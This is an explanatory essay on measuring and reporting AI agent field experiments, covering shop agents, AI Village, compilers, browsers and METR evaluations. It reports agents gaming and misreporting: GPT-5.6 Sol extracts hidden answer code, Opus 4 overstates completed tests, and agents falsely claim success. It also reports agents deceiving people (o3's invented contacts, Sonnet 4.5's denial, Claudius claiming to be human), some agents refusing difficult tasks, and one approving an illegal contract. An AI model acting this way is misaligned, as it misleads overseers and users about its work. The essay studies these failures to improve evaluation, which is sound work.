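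In a shop, capability and alignment are harder to separate. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests, according to etailment. An agent that treats customers generously because it suspects a test will then earn less than it would unobserved. Profit is a capability measure, but it depends on choices that awareness of a test can alter. The CRUX argument is therefore best suited to goals with a clear end point and few profitable ways to misbehave.

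### When one agent's mistake becomes everyone's

*Interference* occurs when one participant's treatment or behaviour affects another's outcome. It is common when agents share a chat or customers share a shop, and it can make comparisons between participants misleading.

The best-documented case is the list of 93 contacts that o3 invented while the AI Village's agents were planning their event in the park. Tekofsky attributes the other agents' belief in the list to sycophancy. Each agent lost more than eight hours to it, which was over four days' work because the Village ran for two hours a day at the time.

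A comparison of the agents' results would hide most of this damage. Suppose three good agents would each have recruited 10 guests, and a weaker one 5. The weaker agent's false claim wastes 40% of everyone's time, so the good agents recruit 6 each and the weaker one 3. The gap between them shrinks from 5 guests to 3, which makes the weaker agent look closer to the others than it is. Its result also doesn't include the 12 guests that the others lost because of its claim.

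Interference also affects comparisons over time. The organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading false information. Agents that joined later had one fewer source of distraction, so some of the improvement Tekofsky sees between early and late 2025 may come from o3's absence.

Agents sometimes hold on to a false belief after it has been corrected. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a day that the agents spent searching for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting, and one later recorded the episode as a formative moment in the Village's history. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the chat and then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped record, but the agent that had first noticed the confession still apologised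 for spreading unverified information.

These are anecdotes from one group of agents, but Kozobarich also cites an experiment in which researchers exposed agents to persuasive false evidence from other agents in a group discussion. The agents later adopted the false claims as memories. Since the researchers controlled what the agents heard, the experiment is better evidence that the discussion caused the error.

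Customers also interfere with each other. In Project Vend's first phase, Claudius gave some customers discounts, then let many others reduce their quoted prices because of those discounts. At the *Wall Street Journal*, one reporter invented a rule that made everything free for the whole newsroom. Seventy reporters in one chat therefore provide less information than seventy independent tests would. If outcomes for customers in the same chat have a correlation of *r*, *n* customers give about as much information on the average outcome as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent customers. With 70 customers and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine.

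Giving customers private chats would reduce the problem, though colleagues can still tell each other about their chats. A team that wants to test a new discount policy should assign it to whole shops or offices and count each one as a single case. It can also put separate copies of an agent in groups that don't communicate with each other.

### Finding more ordinary conditions

Researchers can recruit people with no connection to the project to deal with the agent. Paid shoppers with written instructions can test how it handles haggling, complaints and honest mistakes, and researchers can present every version of the agent with the same mix. But people spending a researcher's money reveal little about what they would buy with their own. To estimate sales, researchers need real customers, preferably from several workplaces outside the AI industry, chosen at random from those willing to take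 part. Not telling customers that an AI runs the shop could make it less of a novelty, but then they couldn't give informed consent to the experiment.

A *run-in period*, which the team excludes from the main results, gives the novelty time to fade. The team should fix its length in advance, because otherwise they may be tempted to start the main results just after a bad month. Anthropic's employees took many months to tire of Claudius, so a run-in period might have lasted longer than the whole three-week newspaper test. The agent also accumulates memories during this period. If the question is how a newly installed agent performs, the team can clear its memory at the end of the period, as long as they keep the records of stock and unpaid bills.

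An agent's awareness that it is being tested or watched is harder to remove, but a team can record it. The team can mark each point in the log where the agent mentions a test, a simulation or an audience, and check whether its behaviour changes afterwards. It can also copy the agent at several stages of the run and ask each copy what it thinks is going on, since asking the original would give it the idea that it is being tested.

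Separate figures for hostile and ordinary dealings would help most with a shop like Claudius's. Anthropic already describes the difference in words, reporting that in the second phase Claudius became much better at business with customers acting in good faith but remained vulnerable to those who were not. With numbers, readers could adapt the result to their own customers. Suppose an ordinary dealing earns $2 and a hostile one loses $15. The shop would lose an average of $1.40 per dealing if 20% of dealings were hostile, but make $1.66 if only 2% were. It would break even at about 12%.

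Someone has to decide which dealings were hostile, preferably without knowing how they ended, because it is easy to call every loss an attack. The person who offered Claudius $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks may have been joking, or may have really wanted the drinks. The calculation also assumes that each attack costs only what the attacker takes, so it would badly underestimate the losses in a shop where one forged document makes everything free.

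## How can success at an open-ended goal be measured?

Before choosing a measure, researchers have to decide what a successful run would prove. Otherwise readers have to guess, as with Anthropic's C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 100,000 lines of code. It passed nearly all the tests in most suites and could build the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom.

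Readers disagreed about the compiler partly because they applied different standards. Kapoor and colleagues explain that enthusiasts compared it with what earlier agents could do, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Expertise alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compiler projects, was generally impressed. Carlini's account supports some claims about the compiler much better than others.

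| Claim | Evidence in Carlini's account | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can make progress for two weeks on a well-specified program | The compiler builds large projects, which the previous model's version could not | Yes |
| The compiler can build Linux without another compiler | It can for ARM and RISC-V processors, but for x86 it hands one start-up stage to GCC, an established compiler | Partly |
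| It produces efficient programs | Its output with every optimisation on is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off | No |
| It can replace a production compiler | It fails to build some projects, and new features often broke old ones | No |

Even the second claim needs a rule for what counts as success. Linux limits code for the x86 start-up stage to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so they had it call GCC for that stage, which Carlini calls cheating. He had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, so on x86 theirs doesn't meet his specification, although it does produce a working kernel.

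Carlini's specification described the product he wanted. A claim about the agents also has to include the conditions, as in "Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6, with an expert designing the tests, can write a compiler that builds these five programs for under $20,000." It should also rule out conclusions that readers might wrongly draw from the result, such as that the compiler is fit for general use. Carlini warns that people easily see tests pass and assume the job is done.

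### Sales, subscribers and checkmates

Money and counts are easy to collect and look objective, but an agent can often raise them without doing what the organisers intended. Tekofsky reports that in the AI Village, Gemini 3 Pro reached an empty inbox by archiving every email. The agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed, but the experiment had no control condition. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done a fraction of them, so counts should come from the log, never from the agent's own report.

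The chess tournament is harder to score because the only checkmates came from agents using the chess engine Stockfish. Using it was sensible if the goal was to win by any available means, but those wins don't show how well language models play chess. Tekofsky lists DeepSeek's victory with Stockfish as one of the few clear wins by a model from outside Anthropic, but puts "won" in quotation marks.

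Counting completed matches avoids the Stockfish problem, but it can mix skill at operating a website with the separate, also useful, ability to find a way around it. According to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, a summary that Claude wrote and that may contain errors, most agents gave up on the chess site's interface and wrote programs that exchanged moves with the site directly, at superhuman speed. Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Sonnet 3.7 completed 8, a difference that may partly reflect which agent found this shortcut first.

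### Acceptance by an outside body

Approval from an outside body such as Apple is more credible than the experimenters' opinion because that body has no stake in the experiment. But the body checks only what matters to it. Apple approved the CRUX #1 app even though the app's sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. Kapoor and colleagues call platform acceptance a coarse signal of quality. Acceptance was still a good primary measure for CRUX #1 because the claim was about getting an app published.

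Acceptance is a weaker measure for research papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two tests at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

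### Grades from the people who know the question best

Kirgis and colleagues designed their study of two unpublished papers to avoid these problems. In such "shadow evaluations", the agent can't look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

Both papers were NeurIPS submissions. The first paper's question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second's was how to build a detector that flags when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

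Each question went to Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and full use of a virtual machine and the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The team intervened three times: to patch a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

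| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| **Overall** | **2/6** | **1/6** |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The written reviews are more informative than the scores. David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, objected that the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which is close to circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

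A score of 1 or 2 out of 6 also doesn't reflect what went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem themselves, and both graders found the initial hypotheses similar to their own. In a survey before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The task also required a paper, with no option to abstain, so an agent that concluded it had found nothing worth publishing would still have had to write a weak one.

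### When the grader has already answered the question

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and had coauthored the evaluation. Africa wrote in his review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an aside he marked as unsuitable for a real review. He meant that his group wanted a map of traits that could guide future training. The question they gave the agent asked for a method, evidence that the traits were independent, and a test on some further behaviour, but didn't mention that larger purpose. He was therefore judging the paper against a goal the agent hadn't been given.

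A reviewer's expertise can also help the agent. Nguyen accepted its finding that certain signals don't work because it matched his own experience. A reviewer without that experience might have blamed the negative result on the agent's experiments.

The bias would have to be large to change the verdicts, because the lowest favourable score on the form is 4 and the graders would have had to mark one paper down by two points and the other by three. Most of their objections are specific enough for another expert to check. The agents' AI reviewers, which saw only the finished papers, found many of the same faults, though they usually gave a milder "weak reject". This agreement is modest support for the graders' verdicts, because neither paper was good and nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

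A larger study could fix this by giving outside experts the agent's paper, the original, and an ordinary rejected submission, all without names. If the experts can't tell the original from the rejected paper, their low grade for the agent's paper means little. The original authors could separately check the agent's paper for errors, where their knowledge is most valuable. Full blinding would probably fail, though, because both reviewers complained about the agents' dense prose, which could reveal which paper an agent wrote.

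### Milestones, failures and interventions

A final result doesn't show where a run went wrong, so Li and colleagues scored three parts of the process on their 36 research tasks. "Solution framing" measures how early and how far an agent's best result improves. "Execution" measures whether each saved version works, and "feedback control" measures whether the agent keeps its best version and recovers from setbacks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores and the same framing score, 0.555. But GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini at feedback control (0.920 against 0.858), so a team would work on different things to improve each agent.

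An agent can get a high process score while achieving little. LongCat-2.0 had the best feedback control of the seven models but the second-lowest final score. An agent that makes one small improvement and stops gets full marks for keeping its best version, because it has lost nothing. The method also needs an automatic checker at every step. A shop has no such checker, so its team would have to use milestones such as the first sale or the first profitable week. Milestones are rarely equally hard to reach. The Pokemon agent, for example, spent 80 hours in one area.

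*Time to first serious failure* suits agents that will work unattended, but researchers first have to define "serious". In CRUX #1, the agent invented a phone number while filling in Apple's forms. If that counts, the first serious failure came within the first 45 minutes of a ten-day run. The team noticed it only later, so researchers have to take the time of failure from the log, not from when someone notices the problem. A run with no failures is also only limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If failures occur at a constant rate, 56 days without one are compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of one failure every 19 days.

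Interventions per hour can be a badly misleading measure. CRUX #1 had five interventions in about 240 hours, or one every 48 hours. The shadow evaluations had the same rate, with three in 144 hours, but the CRUX #1 agent published its app, while the agents in the shadow evaluations wrote papers that their graders rejected. The rate also depends on waiting time. If Apple had answered in one day instead of ten, the same five interventions would have come to one every five hours. A rate per completed task, or per hour of active work, doesn't depend on how long others take to respond.

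### Results per dollar

Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting cost alongside capability, because agents often achieve more with a larger budget. Li and colleagues' data show why the two should be reported separately. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 at $89.90 a run, and LongCat-2.0 averaged 0.572 at $3.90. LongCat's score per dollar is about 18 times higher, but that ratio doesn't help someone who needs a score above 0.7.

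Comparing the extra cost with the gain in score is more helpful. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 at $16.50 a run, while Opus costs $73 more a run and averages 0.076 higher. For the best of three runs, Opus costs about $220 more and scores only 0.018 higher. These prices exclude discounts for repeated input, so actual bills may be lower.

An agent may also spend much less than its budget. The shadow-evaluation agents had $3,000 each, but one spent just over a third of it and the other about 40%. Their grades therefore reflect what they produced for roughly $1,000 to $1,200, and both chose to stop with money left.

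### How the treatment of cheating can decide the result

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task disallows. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

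| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The rule also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus.

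As a smaller example, suppose an agent makes 20 attempts, with 8 honest successes, 4 honest failures and 8 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the researchers discard those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Even discarding them assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. In METR's case, it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

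Counting cheating as failure is the best default for measuring how often an agent will deliver honest work. It can understate ability, since an agent that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Reports should therefore give the number of cheating attempts next to the score. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

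This problem is harder in field experiments because they usually have no written list of disallowed methods, and with only one run, a disputed decision can't be averaged out. In the AI Village, for example, the only wins by checkmate relied on Stockfish, so they count only if Stockfish was allowed.

### A plan for an eight-week shop

Suppose a team wants to test the claim that its agent can run an office shop for eight weeks, with staff only restocking shelves and giving legally required approvals, and earn more than a self-service fridge with fixed prices. The fridge made $400 over a comparable period. Before the shop opens, the team writes down the following rules.

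| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Primary outcome** | Trading profit over all 56 days: sales minus the cost of goods sold, refunds, gifts, spoilage and fees. Unsold stock counts at its purchase price or resale value, whichever is lower. |
| **Secondary outcome: service** | Share of orders that arrive by the promised date at the quoted price. |
| **Secondary outcome: safety** | Days until the first serious failure: an illegal purchase, a false statement to a customer about payment or delivery, or one decision that loses over $100. |
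| **Secondary outcome: autonomy** | Avoidable staff interventions per 100 sales. |
| **Cheating** | Profit from deceiving customers, faking sales or bypassing the payment system doesn't count. The team also publishes the total with it included. |
| **Stopped runs** | If the agent runs out of money or the team stops it for misconduct, the run is a failure, and the team reports the profit or loss to date. If an outside event ends the run, it is incomplete, and any restart is a new run. |
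| **Cost** | Model usage, software and staff time at $50 an hour, with setup listed separately. |

Choosing one primary outcome in advance limits the team's freedom to pick whichever measure looks best once the results are in. If four unrelated measures each have a 20% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one does is 59%. For an agent running a business, profit is a better measure than sales because the agent can sell any amount by pricing below cost. Profit also depends on how the team values unsold stock. If the agent still holds metal cubes that cost $400 and would resell for $100, the team subtracts the $300 difference from profit.

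Suppose the shop sells goods for $3,200. The goods cost $2,100, refunds come to $150, gifts and spoilage to $260, and fees to $90. The profit is $600, apparently above the fridge's $400. But the log shows that the agent advertised discounts from earlier prices it had invented, and that $250 of the profit came from those sales. The cheating rule excludes that $250, which leaves $350, so the claim fails. Without a rule, the team would have been tempted to call the invented prices ordinary marketing. Someone who doesn't know the profit should decide such cases. Losses to customers who trick the agent still count, since resisting tricks is part of the agent's job.

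How a team counts stopped runs can matter as much. If the team opens four shops, and three finish with a profit of $300 while one closes in week three after losing $500, the average profit is $100. Leaving out the closed shop would raise it to $300. Extensions cause a similar problem. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra day because the drafts fell short of the agents' own standard. That was reasonable in a search for the upper limit of the agents' ability, and neither paper succeeded even with the extra time. Still, a team that extends a run should report the result at both deadlines.

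Suppose operating the shop took $900 of model usage and $1,000 of staff time (20 hours). Subtracting these costs turns the $350 profit into a $1,550 loss. The team should report both figures. Readers can use the first to judge whether the agent made good trading decisions, and the second to judge whether the arrangement is worth copying at current prices. Restocking the fridge also takes staff time, so any comparison after costs must subtract that too.

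### Does a fixed measure turn the experiment into a benchmark?

A fixed measure seems to bring back a problem that field experiments were meant to avoid, because developers can optimise for anything a program can score. Kapoor and colleagues mention models that always guess on multiple-choice medical questions, which raises their scores but would harm patients in a clinic. Li and colleagues' agents worked towards a numerical score and mostly adapted or combined known techniques. Only three of 252 top solutions qualified as novel. But the score can't be the whole explanation, because the shadow-evaluation agents had no numerical score and still produced little that was new.

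The risk that developers will train on a task depends mainly on how widely it is reused. One team measuring one shop's profit gives them little to train on. A task that many groups repeat in the same form becomes a benchmark, but being able to compare models is sometimes worth that risk. Carlini has given the compiler project to successive Claude 4 models. Early Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. He could make that comparison because the task stayed the same. A shop team could keep its definition of profit from one study to the next while changing the office, the products and the customers.

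The objection is stronger against a report that contains only the planned figures. No measure chosen in advance would have covered the CRUX agent's unprompted decision to make its status checks cheaper. The team should therefore keep its close reading of the log open-ended and label the findings as unplanned. It also doesn't have to tell the agent every measure. It can ask for an honest profit without mentioning that it counts interventions, so that the agent has less reason to avoid asking for help.

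## Do published accounts represent what happened?

Most people learn about a field experiment from a blog post or a news story, and very few read the log. The picture they get can be badly wrong even if nobody lies, because information can be lost at four stages. A team may never publish an experiment, or may publish it but leave out some of the runs. Someone then picks a few episodes from weeks of activity in the published runs, and other people retell those episodes, usually with less detail each time.

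### How selection makes rare events look common

Suppose 5% of runs contain a striking episode, and a team publishes nothing until one of its runs does. After twenty runs, the chance that at least one contains such an episode is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Readers then see only the striking run and don't learn about the others. The same happens if twenty teams do one run each and only those with a striking episode publish.

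Selective publication can make episodes look much more common than they are. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain an episode, and teams publish all 50 but only a tenth of the other 950, readers see 145 reports. About 34% of those describe an episode, roughly seven times the true rate of 5%. Readers could correct for this if they knew what share of uneventful runs goes unpublished, but nobody counts those runs.

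Longer runs are more likely to include unusual behavior. If an agent behaves bizarrely on 1% of nights, a 30-night run has a 26% chance of at least one bizarre night, and a 200-night run has an 87% chance. A report that focuses on the strangest night will make the agent in the longer run look less stable, even though both agents behave bizarrely at the same rate.

Selective reporting is particularly easy with research papers written by AI because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the papers are cheap to produce and a developer need never mention the rejected ones. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of getting past reviewers, twenty submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Readers can judge an acceptance much better if they know how many papers were submitted. According to Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work, AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana,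 had three manuscripts under review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That result is compatible with an acceptance rate anywhere from 1% to 91%, but a reader can at least calculate this range. The survey gives no number of submissions for Zochi, a system whose developer reported a paper accepted at a leading language-technology conference.

Leaving out runs can make an agent look better or worse. Before their two main runs, Kirgis and colleagues made two dry runs on the same papers with the model's reasoning switched off, and thought the results too poor to send to the human graders. The published grades therefore describe the better attempts, and the agents still failed. Dry runs like these are good practice, and the team disclosed them. They would be a problem only if a report presented the final attempt as the first.

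### One episode from Project Vend, retold

In its account of the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic writes that staff would "sometimes wake up to find" that Claudius and its CEO, Seymour Cash, had been chatting all night and had drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic prints part of one exchange and reports that the two agents had a private channel for discussing business, that they ran on the same underlying model, and that more aggressive prompting eventually stopped the rambling.

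Anthropic doesn't say on how many nights this happened. Over 150 nights, "sometimes" could mean three (2%) or thirty (20%), and a business would react very differently to the two. The printed exchange doesn't help, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it was typical or the strangest one.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* puts the chats in its headline and says the agents "spent their nights" on such topics instead of sales strategy. It leaves out the word "sometimes", the shared model and the later fix, so an occasional fault that the team had already repaired reads as a habit. The article also puts the phrase "infinite perfection" in quotation marks, though it doesn't occur in the text of Anthropic's report.

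The same article also misreports another episode. According to Anthropic, staff were voting on a *name* for the CEO agent when Claudius got confused and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected CEO. The overseers then took back control and gave it to Seymour, whom they had already chosen. The Decoder instead reports that Claudius took control from Seymour, the sitting CEO. Anthropic partly invited the mistake by telling the story under the joking heading "Imposter CEO" and beginning with a threat to the CEO's position.

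Context can also disappear when an organisation retells its own story, and a brief episode can then read like a general trait. In its first report, Anthropic writes that Claudius claimed to be human on 31 March and 1 April 2025, during a month-long run, after inventing a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. Anthropic explains that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive" and declines to predict widespread identity crises "based on this one example". Its December report mentions only a "strange identity crisis" and a blue blazer, without the dates, the setup or the warning against generalising. The Decoder writes only that Claudius "suffered an identity crisis".

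### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser. In the launch post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin writes that agents worked for close to a week to build a browser "from scratch" and produced over a million lines of code. He calls this "real progress" but does not say whether the code compiles into a program that can run. In a post that drew more than six million views, the company's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works".

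Cursor had released the code, so outsiders could check it. Two days after the launch, the blogger embedding-shapes reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The project's automatic checks were also failing, and none of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly.

Three days later, Willison (2026) reached quite a different verdict in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's. He followed newly added build instructions and got a working window. Google's home page had a huge stray plus sign, but the pages he tried were legible and looked mostly correct, which he found very impressive. He doesn't mention who had repaired the build, which matters for any claim that the agents worked alone.

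| Claim at launch | What came out later |
|---|---|
| The agents built a web browser | It could display real pages once someone had fixed the build, but it could not yet run JavaScript, which many sites need |
| They built it from scratch | The agents also used existing libraries, including one for page layout |
| They worked for a week without human intervention | Nobody could steer a run once it had started, but the team changed the instructions as the project went on, and several earlier designs failed |

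Most of these corrections come from Lin himself. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) asked him about the libraries, and Lin replied that his instructions had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* then gave a much fuller history. He had started with a single agent, which lost track of its work. In later versions with many agents, the agents got stuck waiting for each other or refused difficult tasks. He writes that the team altered the instructions because "we wanted to see success in our research projects". That is a normal way to develop a system, but the week-long run used the design that remained after a long search, and readers of the launch post saw only part of that search.

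Lin's history also weakens the critic's case. The team had allowed small errors because, when every commit had to be perfect, a single mistake could halt the whole swarm. At the agents' peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 consecutive commits cover six minutes, so they are poor evidence for the critic's suggestion that the browser had never compiled. They are still good evidence that Cursor released broken code with a triumphant announcement. One sentence in the launch post about the state of the code would have prevented most of the argument.

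Press coverage didn't settle what happened. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, calls the browser buggy and incomplete and quotes a Cursor engineer who wouldn't replace Chrome with it. But the headline includes the phrase "no human help", and the article doesn't mention the failed builds, although it appeared a week after embedding-shapes reported them. The project's reported size also varies. *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, a digest of press coverage, puts it at three million lines. A critic quoted there says two established browser projects do much more with about one million lines each, so the larger count doesn't reflect well on Cursor's browser.

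Even a careful survey can include a doubtful figure. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the browser used about 3 billion tokens, the word fragments companies charge for when people use their models, at a cost of $10,000 to $50,000. In the launch post, Lin refers to "trillions of tokens". At the price implied by the survey, one trillion tokens would cost between $3.3 million and $16.7 million. Companies usually charge much less for repeated input, but even with a 90% discount, the bill would be at least $330,000. Lin's figure may include other work, so the true cost remains unknown, and the survey's estimate is not a reliable guide to whether a small company could repeat the project.

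### Who tells the story

Cursor sells coding agents and OpenAI's model powered the browser, so both companies gain if readers are impressed. OpenAI supplied an engineer to praise the result in Goldman's article. Companies also choose which documents include a claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks of work. OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

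Commercial interest doesn't always favour success stories. Anthropic published Claudius's losses and embarrassing mistakes in detail, and a company's admissions about its own product deserve more trust than its claims of success. But the failures it published were also very entertaining. Dull failures, such as slow replies or slightly wrong stock counts, may have been more common and cost more money.

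Expectations can influence independent researchers too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have more readily noticed failures in their logs that matched what they expected to find. They released reviews and other records so that readers could check.

Agents' accounts of their own work are even less reliable. Lin's first agent "frequently stopped to proclaim success despite being far from it", and an agent with a later design also claimed too early that it had finished. In the night-time exchange that Anthropic published, Seymour Cash celebrates a business pipeline "across 4 continents", although the shops were in San Francisco, New York and London. The length stated in the exchange, 12 hours and 47 minutes, needs checking against the timestamps for the same reason. Cross-checking can catch false reports. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or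 misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five before the final draft.

In the AI Village, a language model writes the public history of each goal, which can introduce further errors. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* carries the notice "Summarized by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so might contain inaccuracies", and it does contain one. The summary lists six channels through which the agents tried to recruit participants, and attributes only the failure on Discord to a CAPTCHA. The others failed for reasons such as suspended accounts and a verification email that never arrived. Yet the closing "takeaway" says that CAPTCHAs blocked *all* the major channels.

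The summary also repeats the agents' own mistakes. The agents believed that a bug, which they named B-026, was making their shared documents disappear. A human told them that most such problems came from their misuse of the software. The summary reports this correction, but elsewhere it describes the "notorious B-026 bug" as real and ends with the bug preventing its own documentation. These histories are useful for finding the right day in the log, but too unreliable to cite as evidence of what happened that day.

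### What anecdotes can do

Single episodes can still be useful evidence. In medicine, a case report describes one patient or a few, and is often the earliest sign of a new harm. In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* about severe birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether other doctors had seen the same. Such defects were otherwise so rare that a handful of cases was alarming. Some agent failures are just as unusual. If an agent running a shop says it is wearing a blazer, that one episode is enough to reveal a kind of fault that ordinary shop software doesn't have.

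An episode can also refute a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that a second agent with approval power will never let an illegal deal through. In Project Vend, Seymour Cash had that power, but instead of stopping the illegal onion contract, it called the contract "brilliant" and drafted the terms. If the log confirms this, one case is enough to refute the claim, but it doesn't show how often such agents fail.

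### Reporting rules from medicine

Medical journals have dealt with selective and incomplete reports for much longer than AI researchers have, and two of their standards could be adapted. One is CARE, a checklist for case reports published in 2013, which asks for a timeline, the patient's relevant history, the treatment and what happened afterwards. If Anthropic had reported the night-time chats this way, readers would have the dates, the prompts before and after the fix, and the number of nights since then without such chats.

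CONSORT, a standard for randomised trials, includes a flow diagram that shows how many people entered the trial, how many dropped out and why, and how many the researchers analysed. An agent study could publish a similar diagram of its runs, with separate boxes for rehearsals, crashes and restarts. If Cursor had published one, it would have shown the abandoned designs as well as the successful week.

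*M-CARE* (2026) adapts CARE to AI models and applies it to 20 cases. Each report specifies the model, its configuration (including system prompts and environment), the method of observation and the data supporting the conclusion. *Model Medicine* (2026) argues that without a common format, the cases would become "an incomparable collection of anecdotes". It also distinguishes a model's behaviour under a stress test from a diagnosis of its ordinary behaviour. That distinction would have helped readers of accounts of the *Wall Street Journal* test, in which reporters deliberately tried to make the shop fail.

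M-CARE's language of disorders and diagnosis needs caution because it suggests a lasting condition inside the model, while one night of strange behaviour may come from the prompts or from another agent. *Model Medicine* also adds a "Model Perspective" section for the model's own account. This account is worth recording, but given how agents describe their achievements, researchers should treat it as more behaviour to explain rather than as an explanation.

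A shared format also doesn't prevent selection. If somebody chose which twenty cases to report, those cases can't show how often a behaviour occurs, however well documented they are. CONSORT's counts address this better than CARE's descriptions, so an agent study needs counts as well as descriptions.

### A minimum report

Five items would let readers judge how far a published account represents the whole experiment. The examples below describe an invented shop.

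| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs started** | Every attempt, including rehearsals and earlier versions | Seven runs: three rehearsals and four main runs |
| **Runs stopped** | When each run ended, who or what ended it, and why | One main run ended on day 19, when staff stopped it after it sent false invoices |
| **Choice of episodes** | Who chose them, from what material, and by what rule | Two staff members read every flagged message and chose the five most costly mistakes |
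| **Frequency** | How often each behaviour occurred, out of how many opportunities | All-night chats on 6 of 150 nights, all before a change of prompt on night 40 |
| **Funding** | Who paid, what they supplied, and whether they could change the text | The model's developer gave $5,000 in credits and read a draft but had no veto |

Publishing one or two randomly chosen days alongside the striking episodes would also help readers see what the agent does when nothing remarkable happens. The choice has to be random because a team asked for a "typical" day will probably pick a good one.

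The frequency row should include behaviours that the team looked for and didn't find. If the team found no all-night chats in 150 independent nights, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is 2% of nights. If a report leaves out the zero, readers can't tell whether the behaviour didn't occur or nobody looked for it.

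## What should be recorded and released?

Even when a report is careful, readers have to trust its numbers unless they can check them against the log. A log is complete if an outsider could reconstruct the run from it without asking the team. Keeping a complete log takes planning, because a field experiment involves people, websites and deliveries that the scaffold doesn't record automatically.

### What a complete log contains

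A *system prompt* contains the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. A *sub-agent* is a helper that the main agent starts and gives a task. A *context compaction* happens when the scaffold replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary because the conversation has grown too long for the model to read at once.

| Record | What to save | Question that goes unanswered without it |
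|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Run number, exact model version, settings such as reasoning effort, scaffold version | Which system produced the result? |
| **Instructions** | System prompts, tool definitions and every revision of them | Did the agent choose this behaviour, or did someone tell it to? |
| **Actions** | Every call with its full result, including errors and screenshots | Did the agent do what it claimed? |
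| **Memory** | Each version of the agent's notes and working files | What did the agent know when it decided? |
| **Context changes** | The text before and after each compaction or restart | Did the agent ignore an instruction or lose it? |
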